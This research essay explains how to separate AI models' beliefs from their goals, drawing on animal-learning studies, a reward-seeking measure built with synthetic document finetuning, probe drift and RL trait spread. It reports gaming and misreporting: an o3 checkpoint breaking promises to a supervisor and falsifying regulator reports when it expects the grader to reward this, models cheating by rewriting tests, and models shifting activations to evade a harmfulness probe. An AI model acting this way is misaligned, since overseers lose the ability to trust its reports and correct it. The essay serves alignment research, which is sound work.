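*Outcome devaluation* changes whether the rat still wants the result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and then eats or drinks its fill of one of them. If it is full of pellets and remembers which action produces them, it should now prefer the chain. Researchers usually run this test without delivering any food, because the rat could otherwise learn to avoid the lever by finding the pellets unappealing, without using what it already knew.

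Rats respond to both changes early in training, but after long practice their behaviour becomes habitual and they respond to neither, as Balleine explains in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*. Goal-directed and habitual control depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, ignore both changes even without long practice. Switching off a neighbouring part makes well-practised rats sensitive to both again.

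Contingency degradation is easy to apply to the shop's assistant. The developer could teach it that customers buy the blender equally often whether or not the assistant recommends it. Devaluation is harder to apply, because a language model can't eat a food until it stops wanting it. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a human version in which people tilt a vending machine left or right to get different items, and the researchers then tell them that one item is now worth fewer credits. In the terms used here, this changes a belief, because the participants want credits as much as before but have learned that one item brings fewer of them.

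Telling the assistant that the shop no longer profits from the blender would also change only a belief. The developer would need something like steering or further training to change what the assistant wants for its own sake.

Before testing people's choices, the vending-machine researchers also check that participants can correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt produces which item. Balleine's group found that people with chronic schizophrenia could describe what their actions led to, but were much worse than healthy people at changing their choices when an outcome lost its value. Without a separate check of their knowledge, a researcher might have concluded from their choices that they didn't know how the machine worked.

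### When new knowledge doesn't reach a choice

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared two changes that should have the same effect on a person's choice. In each of 20 games, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In some games the researchers had swapped the rewards at the end, and in others they had swapped which ending followed which middle picture. After either change, the opening picture that had led to the smaller reward now led to the larger one. The participants then said which opening picture they preferred.

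Someone who worked through each sequence step by step would adjust equally well to the swapped rewards and the changed routes, while someone who had stored only a value for each opening picture would adjust to neither. The participants adjusted to both, but more to the swapped rewards. The successor representation predicts this difference because it stores expected outcomes separately from their rewards. A person can combine new rewards with the stored expectations immediately, but a changed route makes those expectations out of date, and the participants couldn't update them without following the new route from its start, which they hadn't done. Since they still adjusted somewhat to the new routes, Momennejad and colleagues concluded that they combined stored expectations with step-by-step planning.

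People may learn about rewards faster than about routes, but that can't be the whole explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner. Momennejad and colleagues addressed the possibility in a second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a new reward changed which way it was best to turn in a middle room. The participants had to learn only about a reward, but they adjusted about as poorly as they did to a changed route.

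The same thing could happen to the shop's assistant. It might learn that the grader now prefers a rival blender and still have the goal of getting the grader's approval, but keep promoting the old blender because the new belief hasn't affected the part of the network that picks recommendations. So if changing a belief doesn't change the behaviour, the researcher can't immediately conclude that the goal is absent.

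### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues use this approach to measure reward-seeking, which they define in practice as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards.

The easiest way to change that belief is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. This worked on models that the researchers had instructed to favour a particular party, but it did not consistently rank earlier and later versions of the same model. A capable model may recognise the stated conflict as a test. For GPT-5.5, they put the conflict in the user's message and measured how strongly the model sided with the grader. It favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. After they added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, the model sided slightly against the grader, by 5 and 9 points respectively.

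Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief beforehand, with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Their first documents described the wishes of only one party, and this also failed. One model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then was finetuned on documents stating that European law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it inferred that leadership would want to comply with the law. They call this *belief transfer*. Similarly, an assistant that learns that the grader rewards the blender may infer that customers like it too, and recommend it for their sake.

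To rule this out, they train two copies of a model on opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers option f and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy chooses f, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

Suppose f is recommending the blender, and the two copies recommend it 70% and 30% of the time. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. An assistant that sided with users would have a negative gap. A habit of naming the blender would raise both rates equally and leave the gap unchanged. Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

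Most of the options were matters of taste in code, such as single or double quotation marks, or two equivalent ways of building a list. The researchers set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, which they expected to matter least. They trained each copy of the model on about 9,200 documents, half about each party in a pair, with the halves matched in length and similar in tone. The documents described what each party favored but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

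They also left out the opening marker and the ordinary web pages that SDF normally includes. In early trials, models could state the new belief when asked but often didn't recall it while writing code. The vending-machine check guards against this gap between what a model knows and what it chooses. Leaving out the marker and web pages improved recall, though it remained low in some tasks.

### Models with a known aim

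Højmark and colleagues first tried the measure on model organisms whose aims they had chosen, to check that it did not always point to the grader. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tasks in which the grader, users and leadership wanted different things, and told it which of them to please. They kept the attempts in which it pleased that party, rewrote its reasoning so that doing so appeared to be its own wish, and trained a fresh copy on the edited attempts. They made one model for each of the three parties.

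On short programming tasks, every model favoured the party it had learned to please. The model that aimed to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on one coding style. Results on three other sets of tasks mostly followed the same pattern, but the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to that model rather than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved the gap towards users on every set of tasks. This supports using the method to compare two versions of a model, as a developer diagnosing an update needs to do, more than it supports interpreting the sign of a single gap. They also acknowledge that the validation is limited, because a fairly small set of examples may have taught these models surface patterns, and a goal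 that develops during long training could be harder to detect.

### Following the grader more as training continues

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one long run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint in 36 ways, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of the contrast.

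The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's stated wishes. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including a standard set of programming exercises.

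Quotation marks aren't a moral matter, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model needs an editing tool to finish its work, and it needs special permission to use the tool. To get that permission, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
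|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 in log-odds for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise when it believed the grader would reward breaking it, and mostly kept it when it believed the grader would reward honesty, even though leadership wanted the opposite each time. In one example that the researchers picked out, the model recalled in its written reasoning that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader's tests would fail if it stopped, and went ahead. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

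The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so that rate doesn't show that the documents made it less honest. The other set of documents brought the rate down to 9%. An ordinary honesty test might therefore give this model a very good score if the model believed that the grader was checking for honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the models learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the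 more reward-seeking of the two.

A narrow habit of rewriting tests wouldn't explain why these models began to follow the grader's taste in code, since the documents didn't mention rewriting tests. The models seem to have learned something more general, which is much closer to a goal than to a habit because it used new information about the grader in a way their training had never demonstrated.

### Did the documents change only the belief?

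This reasoning depends on the goal staying fixed while the belief changes, but the documents had other effects too. On the early checkpoint, *both* sets reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty and promises made these topics more salient to the model. If this affects both copies equally, it doesn't change the gap between them, but neither copy alone is a good guide to how the original model would behave.

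The documents also weakened the goals the researchers had put into their model organisms. Before reading the documents, these models did what their chosen party wanted in about 70% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards the figure was 37 to 46%, still about three times the rate for either of the other parties. If the same happened to o3, the measured gaps may understate how reward-seeking the original checkpoints were.

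Later checkpoints may also have absorbed the new beliefs better, which would widen the gap without any change in goals. All four o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly. But while writing code, the later ones mentioned the documents' claims more often, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. So the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts where the model correctly recalled a preference and made no mistake about the others. The gap still appeared to grow, but this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten sets of tasks they had added for o3.

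It is hard to say whether this correction removes too little or too much. Almost all the mentions were of the grader, and a model whose goal is the grader's approval would probably recall the grader more often. Frequent recall could therefore result from the goal the researchers are trying to measure.

After the model that aimed to please leadership was trained on documents about European law and leadership, it correctly reported the law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents about leadership, it did so every time. Many of the mistakes came from confusing the two parties. But in 18% of its answers in a follow-up test, the model recalled both preferences and then gave leadership's, because it reasoned that leadership would want that. Its goal had distorted a test of its beliefs, and a developer who used only that test might have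 concluded that the model had never learned the law's preference.

The models might also have found some documents more believable than others. The late o3 checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but its ratings were lower for all four parties. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much the model learned from it. They also searched about 80,000 answers from their experiments for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were planted, and found one, though a model could have suspected this without writing it down.

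Each result comes from a single round of fine-tuning. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by at most 4 percentage points. That is small compared with most of the gaps, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily and they used an earlier recipe.

### Why a model might side with the grader

A model might side with the grader without wanting its approval. Some of the documents described the grader as treating a coding style as a sign of expertise, so a model that wanted to write good code could follow the grader because it believed the grader was a better judge than users or executives. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but their reason is that the idea of a grader may be more closely connected with programming than the idea of a user is. They haven't run this test, but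 it would help with both concerns. The expertise explanation fits the honesty results less well, because expertise in Python gives a grader no special authority over promises.

The method also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, since both make a model follow the grader in these tests. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate them, but they note that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to please graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about. Researchers could test for this by training another pair of copies on documents that also say the grader's scores are still recorded but nobody uses them to modify or select models. If the gap disappeared, the model had probably wanted approval for protection. If it remained, the model might value approval for itself, or following the grader might have become automatic, as lever-pressing does in a well-practised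 rat.

These results all come from measuring behaviour, so they show that a model uses its beliefs about the grader, but not where in the network it does so. There is some evidence from inside other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat differently from those that are hard to cheat. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader, but it doesn't identify a state that makes approval the model's goal. A model that used graders only as a guide to what its developers intended might also earn less reward without that information.

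### Changing the belief and the preference together

The table of broken promises covers two beliefs at each of two stages of training. The two stages are meant to vary the goal, but the late checkpoint also differs from the early one in its abilities and knowledge. Steering could change the goal more narrowly, within a single model.

Suppose the developer wants to know why the updated assistant recommends the blender. The developer trains a copy on documents reporting mixed test results, which returns its probability that the blender is reliable to the old value of 0.4. The developer also lowers the value the assistant places on a lasting sale to the old figure of 10, by steering along a preference vector while it reads about such a sale. The developer tries each intervention alone, both together, and neither.

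Four assistants could have produced the same recommendation. The first has a new belief (probability 0.6, value 10), the second has a new goal (probability 0.4, value 15), and the third has both (probability 0.6, value 15). The fourth has only a habit. The rival product is always worth 5. The table shows which assistants would switch to the rival.

| | Preference not steered | Preference steered |
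|---|---|---|
| Belief not edited | None | The one with a new goal |
| Belief edited | The one with a new belief | All except the one with a habit |

The combined condition is essential for the assistant that has both changes. Its expected value for recommending the blender starts at 0.6 × 15 = 9. Editing the belief alone reduces this to 0.4 × 15 = 6, and steering the preference alone reduces it to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant keeps recommending the blender in both cases. Doing both reduces the value to 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is low enough to make the assistant switch. A developer who tried each intervention only separately would see no switch and might conclude that the recommendation is a habit.

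It also matters that both interventions aim for the old values. If the documents instead convinced the assistant that the blender was almost certain to break, the assistant would stop recommending it even if the update had never changed its belief. That would show only that the recommendation depends on reliability, as it did before the update.

The developer can use the warranty and concession tasks to check each intervention. The belief edit shouldn't affect the concession, and the steering shouldn't affect the warranty estimate. If an intervention changes the result of the wrong task, the developer can't interpret the table as intended. The steering may well fail this check, because Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, and the steering in Berg and Kaiser's experiment seemed to teach models that a place was good. The belief edit may fail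 too, since thousands of pages about burnt-out motors might make the assistant dislike the blender as well as doubt it.

Two controls would help: a copy of the model trained on documents about an unrelated product, and a random steering direction of the same size. The developer should also confirm that the preference vector still works after the belief edit, since fine-tuning can make an old probe unreliable.

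An assistant that never switches may have a habit, or it may be acting on a belief or goal that the developer didn't alter. For example, a reward-seeking assistant would ignore the news about reliability. To test for this, the developer would repeat the experiment with two copies that hold opposite beliefs about the grader and customers, and steer against the grader's approval instead of the sale. If the assistant seeks approval, the difference in the copies' behavior should shrink as the steering weakens that goal.

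Researchers have carried out the two halves of this design separately. Slocum and colleagues edited beliefs with documents, and Højmark and colleagues used such edits to measure what models aim at, without steering a preference. Gilg and colleagues steered preferences on Gemma and changed its choices almost completely, but they didn't implant beliefs with documents, and the same steering barely worked on Qwen. None of the three studies tested the combined condition or restored an edited belief and a steered preference to their earlier values. On a model like Qwen, the developer would learn very little from the right-hand column of the table, because an assistant with a new goal might not switch either.

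## Following beliefs and goals through many updates

So far, the developer has compared two versions of the assistant. Suppose the shop now retrains it every week on recent conversations with customers. After 200 updates, or about four years, the developer wants to know which updates changed the assistant's beliefs or goals.

A long record contains evidence that a single comparison lacks. If the assistant learns in update 30 that the manufacturer pays a bonus and starts promoting the blender in update 31, the new goal probably depends on the new belief. If it learns in update 90 that the bonus has ended and keeps promoting the blender anyway, the goal no longer depends on that belief.

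Gradual changes are easier to miss. The value the assistant places on a lasting sale could rise from 10 to 15 over 50 updates, by 0.1 each time. A test that detects only changes of 1 or more would miss every one of these weekly changes. So the developer also has to compare each version with a fixed early one, and a probe fitted on that early version may not work on later ones.

### When the representation moves

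A probe reads a network using a fixed list of weights, but the network's own weights keep changing during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps when the models they were fitted to continued training.

Other probes have lasted much better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, which had been through only pretraining, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors. These were the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by at most 0.027. On requests from other sources, it changed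 by between −0.015 and +0.053.

If a direction turns and nothing else changes, a probe keeps a share of the separation between the two groups equal to the cosine of the angle, or about 87% for a turn of 30°. On the DeepSeek successors, the probes kept 88 to 98%, perhaps because some of the turning was in directions that don't affect the probes' readings. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. So a developer who finds that the truth direction has turned by 30° has little reason to think the assistant's beliefs have changed.

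However, AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful when applied to the original models, and 38 to 68% when applied to the DeepSeek successors. The successors may really have judged more of these requests to be harmful, or the probes' scores may have shifted without any change in the models' judgment.

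Sparse autoencoders vary in the same way. Tsatsos cites work by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version, but one trained on a small Gemma base model worked poorly on its chat version. Andrey Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models remained relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. A feature labelled "reliable appliance" in the first week could therefore need a new label by the hundredth week. Crosscoders don't remove this problem, since each one covers only the versions it was trained on.

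### Four ways to keep measuring

Suppose a truth probe gives true statements an average score of 2, false ones an average of −2, and "this blender is reliable" a score of −1. A year later, the developer has left the probe unchanged, but every score has fallen by 3. This *frozen probe* now gives the blender statement −4, so the model appears to disbelieve it much more firmly. But the probe also gives true statements an average of −1, so it classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as false.

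*Anchor items* reveal the mistake. These are statements or tasks that stay the same throughout the series and that the updates should not affect, such as plain facts about geography. The developer measures where the blender statement falls between the false anchors and the true ones:

position = (score − average for false anchors) / (average for true anchors − average for false anchors)

The statement's position was (−1 + 2)/4 = 0.25 before and is (−4 + 5)/4 = 0.25 now, so nothing suggests that the belief changed. If the statement had scored −2 instead of −4, its position would have risen to 0.75 even though its raw score had fallen.

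Anchors can move too. Training on insecure code changed how models represented claims about history, and training on a single false fact made models worse at recognising invented things. The developer should use anchors from several unrelated subjects and check that they remain consistent with one another. The developer also has to keep the anchors out of the weekly training data, which could easily include a record of the tests.

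A *refitted probe* is fitted again to each new version of the model. This restores accuracy if the information is still there, but the new probe may measure something else. Suppose the developer fits a preference probe to the assistant's choices every week. In the first week, the assistant chooses what suits its customers, and by week 100 it chooses what it expects the grader to reward. The probes could predict its choices equally well throughout, so their accuracy would not reveal that the goal had changed completely. Truth probes are less prone to this problem because their labels come from facts, not from the model's choices. But a new truth probe might still rely on how ordinary a statement sounds, even if the old one did not.

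The remaining option is to *align the activations*. The developer runs the early version and the current one on the same texts and finds the table of numbers M and the list c that best convert new activations into old ones:

old activation ≈ M · new activation + c

The early probe can then read the converted activations, and this needs no labels. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, such a map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of what the probes had lost, so the representations had also stretched or sheared.

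A flexible map could erase the change the developer is looking for. If the matched texts included many blender reviews, M might learn to convert "reliable" in the new assistant into "unreliable" in the old one, and the early probe would detect no change. Excluding texts about blenders from the matched set helps when the change is a narrow belief, but helps less when it is a new persona, which may affect the activations for every text.

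Using the methods together gives more information than any one of them. On anchor items with known labels, the developer might find one of these patterns:

| Frozen probe | Frozen probe on aligned activations | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The representation has stayed in place |
| Fails | Works | Works | The representation has moved |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The representation has changed in a way the map can't undo, or the new probe reads something else |
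| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it any more |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes cases of the last kind, in which newly fitted probes lost accuracy too. The developer should determine which row applies before interpreting any reading about the blender.

### When training uses the probe

Drift can also result from the training objective. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a fixed probe shifted their activations to evade it and stayed largely harmful, though the feature remained readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes that researchers keep updating as the model changes. Training against the updated probes made models less harmful and more honest, and the properties those probes measured remained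 readable afterwards.

A probe used as a training signal is therefore a poor measure of what the model believed before and after training. A developer who wants to penalise false claims about the blender should keep a separate probe and a set of behavioural tests out of the training.

The models trained with updated probes seldom refused harmful requests outright. They often treated the requests as harmless. For example, one model treated a request about a bomb as a request about cooking. The training might have given the model a false belief about what the user wanted, or a goal of avoiding harm, which it pursued by changing the subject. To help tell these apart, the developer could separately ask the model what the user had probably meant. If the model had only changed the subject, it should still be able to answer correctly.

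### Lost knowledge and lost access

An assistant that gives wrong answers about last year's products may have lost its beliefs about them, or it may only have stopped using what it knows when it answers customers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call the second problem a loss of *task alignment*, the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task.

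To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

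Zheng and colleagues then took saved versions of the model, retrained each one on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The test answers couldn't be inferred from the retraining answers, since knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help in working out another's. A model that had lost the knowledge should therefore have scored close to zero. Versions from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the version from the end of the new training scored 96%. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to the knowledge, although the last few points may have been a loss of the knowledge itself.

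The test works because the facts are arbitrary, so it is harder to apply to goals. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ten examples of an assistant that obeys absolutely, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. They take this as further evidence of spurious forgetting. But refusing is the correct response to every harmful request in the test, so the ten refusals could have taught the model a general habit of refusing without restoring any earlier aim.

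A fairer test of goals would use idiosyncratic preferences that the model can't infer from one another. If the assistant relearned a liking for some recipes, for example, it could guess that it should like the others too. The developer could record the early assistant's choices between hundreds of unrelated tasks, wait until an update disrupted those choices, and then retrain the assistant on half of the originals. If the other half also returned, the old preferences had probably survived.

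Later papers examine how such knowledge becomes hidden. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why so little retraining restores the knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slow drift in the underlying representations. If so, a test's result depends on when the developer runs it, because an assistant that has only stopped using a fact this month could lose it over the following year. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy measured at one moment can't show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

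Further training can improve or worsen a model's access to information it represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Probes classified the statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and further training corrected their answers. Probes also did well at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, but on this task training made the models' own answers worse on average.

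Laubrock also swapped activations between versions to locate the repair. From about the middle of the network onwards, the repair was in the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. A developer who reads activations only at the end of "this blender is reliable" could therefore find no change, even if the activations just before the answer had changed a lot.

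If a belief is a state that a model uses across many tasks, then knowledge that the model stores but no longer uses in any task isn't currently a belief. If the assistant still uses the blender's record to price warranties but not to advise customers, it has kept a weaker form of the belief. The fix is to retrain it on giving advice, because it already knows the record.

### Updates kept in notes

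The shop might leave the weights alone and let the assistant write notes that it reads before each conversation. Neither comparing weights nor recording activations without the notes would then reveal any change. The developer has to run the whole system, including whatever selects the notes the assistant sees.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 1,600 statements to fit truth probes to an unmodified model. It keeps only the probes that separate true from false statements well, then applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model under several system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The developer could use the same design here, treating each week's notes as another system prompt and asking the same anchor questions every time.

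When an assistant's weights and notes may both have changed, a developer can swap them between versions to find which one changed its answer. Suppose last year's assistant estimated the warranty cost at £30 and this year's estimates it at £20. If last year's weights with this year's notes also give £20, and this year's weights with last year's notes give £30, the notes account for the difference. The developer can then delete one note at a time to find which one changed the estimate.

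Although notes are in plain words, their role can be unclear. "The blender is our best product" could be information for the assistant or an instruction to sell the blender. Claims in a prompt also raise a truth probe's score even when the model soon abandons them if challenged, so the developer should repeat the measurement while a customer argues the opposite.

Over many months, a goal could also create beliefs. An assistant with the goal of selling the blender might record every good review and leave out the returns. Later, it would read its notes and sincerely conclude that the blender is reliable. Correcting the notes would remove the belief only until the assistant wrote more notes that left out the returns. To catch this, the developer could give the current assistant and an early version the same month of reviews and returns, start both with empty notes, and compare what they record.

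### Why some traits spread

A developer with 200 updates to check would like to know which are most likely to have changed a goal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. Their equation is the same as one that George Price developed for evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω·Δs

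Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more probable. Δs is the change in s for the same answer.

Suppose half of the assistant's answers name the blender, and the trainer rewards only politeness. If the answers that name the blender happen to be more polite, an update might multiply their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the other answers by 0.8. The covariance between naming the blender and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers naming the blender rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

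For a trait visible in the text, Δs is zero, because an answer that names the blender still names it after the update. But a probe's score for the same answer can change. If the score falls by 0.05 for every answer, the measured trait rises by 0.05 instead of 0.1. The last term of the equation therefore combines real changes inside the model with shifts in the representation alone, and the equation can't separate them.

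Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their test of internal traits by training only the layers above the one they read, so the same text always produced the same activation at that layer. The drawback for a developer is that a probe in the fixed layers can detect a change in what the assistant writes, but not a change in how it interprets a given sentence.

They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of 512 questions. These models may have come to believe that users' suggestions are reliable, acquired a goal of agreeing with users, or formed a habit of copying. Telling the model that this particular user is always wrong would help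 separate the first explanation from the other two, because only a model acting on that belief would have a reason to stop following the suggestions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make some traits more common. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes those pressures quantitatively. *Physics of RL*, a forum post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that one such pressure is more varied training, which makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000.

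Helping the user can also be rewarded in every training environment, so variety alone doesn't determine which general strategy will spread. The traits a model starts with matter too. In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, where training amplifies traits a model already has. Different starting traits might explain why reward-seeking rose during o3's training, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such rise in the open model Olmo 3.

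The order of updates may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments to learn how an agent's history affects what it pursues. The developer should therefore record the sequence of rewards and data along with the saved versions. Without that record, the developer might expect two assistants with the same latest update to have the same goals.

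### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 2 of the 200 updates changed the assistant's goal. The developer has a detector that catches 80% of real goal changes and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other updates. On average, it will produce

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 real alarms

198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

That makes 11.5 alarms, of which about 14% are real, even though the detector classifies about 95% of the updates correctly.

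A second test with the same error rates, applied only to updates that raised an alarm, would leave about 1.3 real alarms and 0.5 false ones. About 72% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two tests together would catch only 64% of real changes. These figures hold only if the tests fail independently. Two probes at the same layer would both fail if the representation there moved, so it would be better to follow a probe with a behavioural test such as the concession task.

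Training records can help as much as a second test. If the shop changed its reward scheme in only 10 of the updates, and both goal changes were among them, checking only those 10 would give on average 1.6 real alarms and 0.4 false ones. But a trait can spread without any change to the rewards, as in the arithmetic experiment, and the developer would then be checking the wrong updates.

Changed beliefs make the problem worse, because an assistant that learns about new products every week will change its beliefs far more often than its goals. Suppose 20 updates changed only a belief about a product, and the goal detector wrongly flags 30% of them as goal changes. That adds 6 false alarms to the 8.9 from the other 178 updates that left the goals unchanged. Only 1.6 of the 16.5 alarms, or just under 10%, are then real. If the developer could recognise the 6 false alarms as changes in belief,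 for example from the warranty estimates, the share of real alarms would rise to about 15%.
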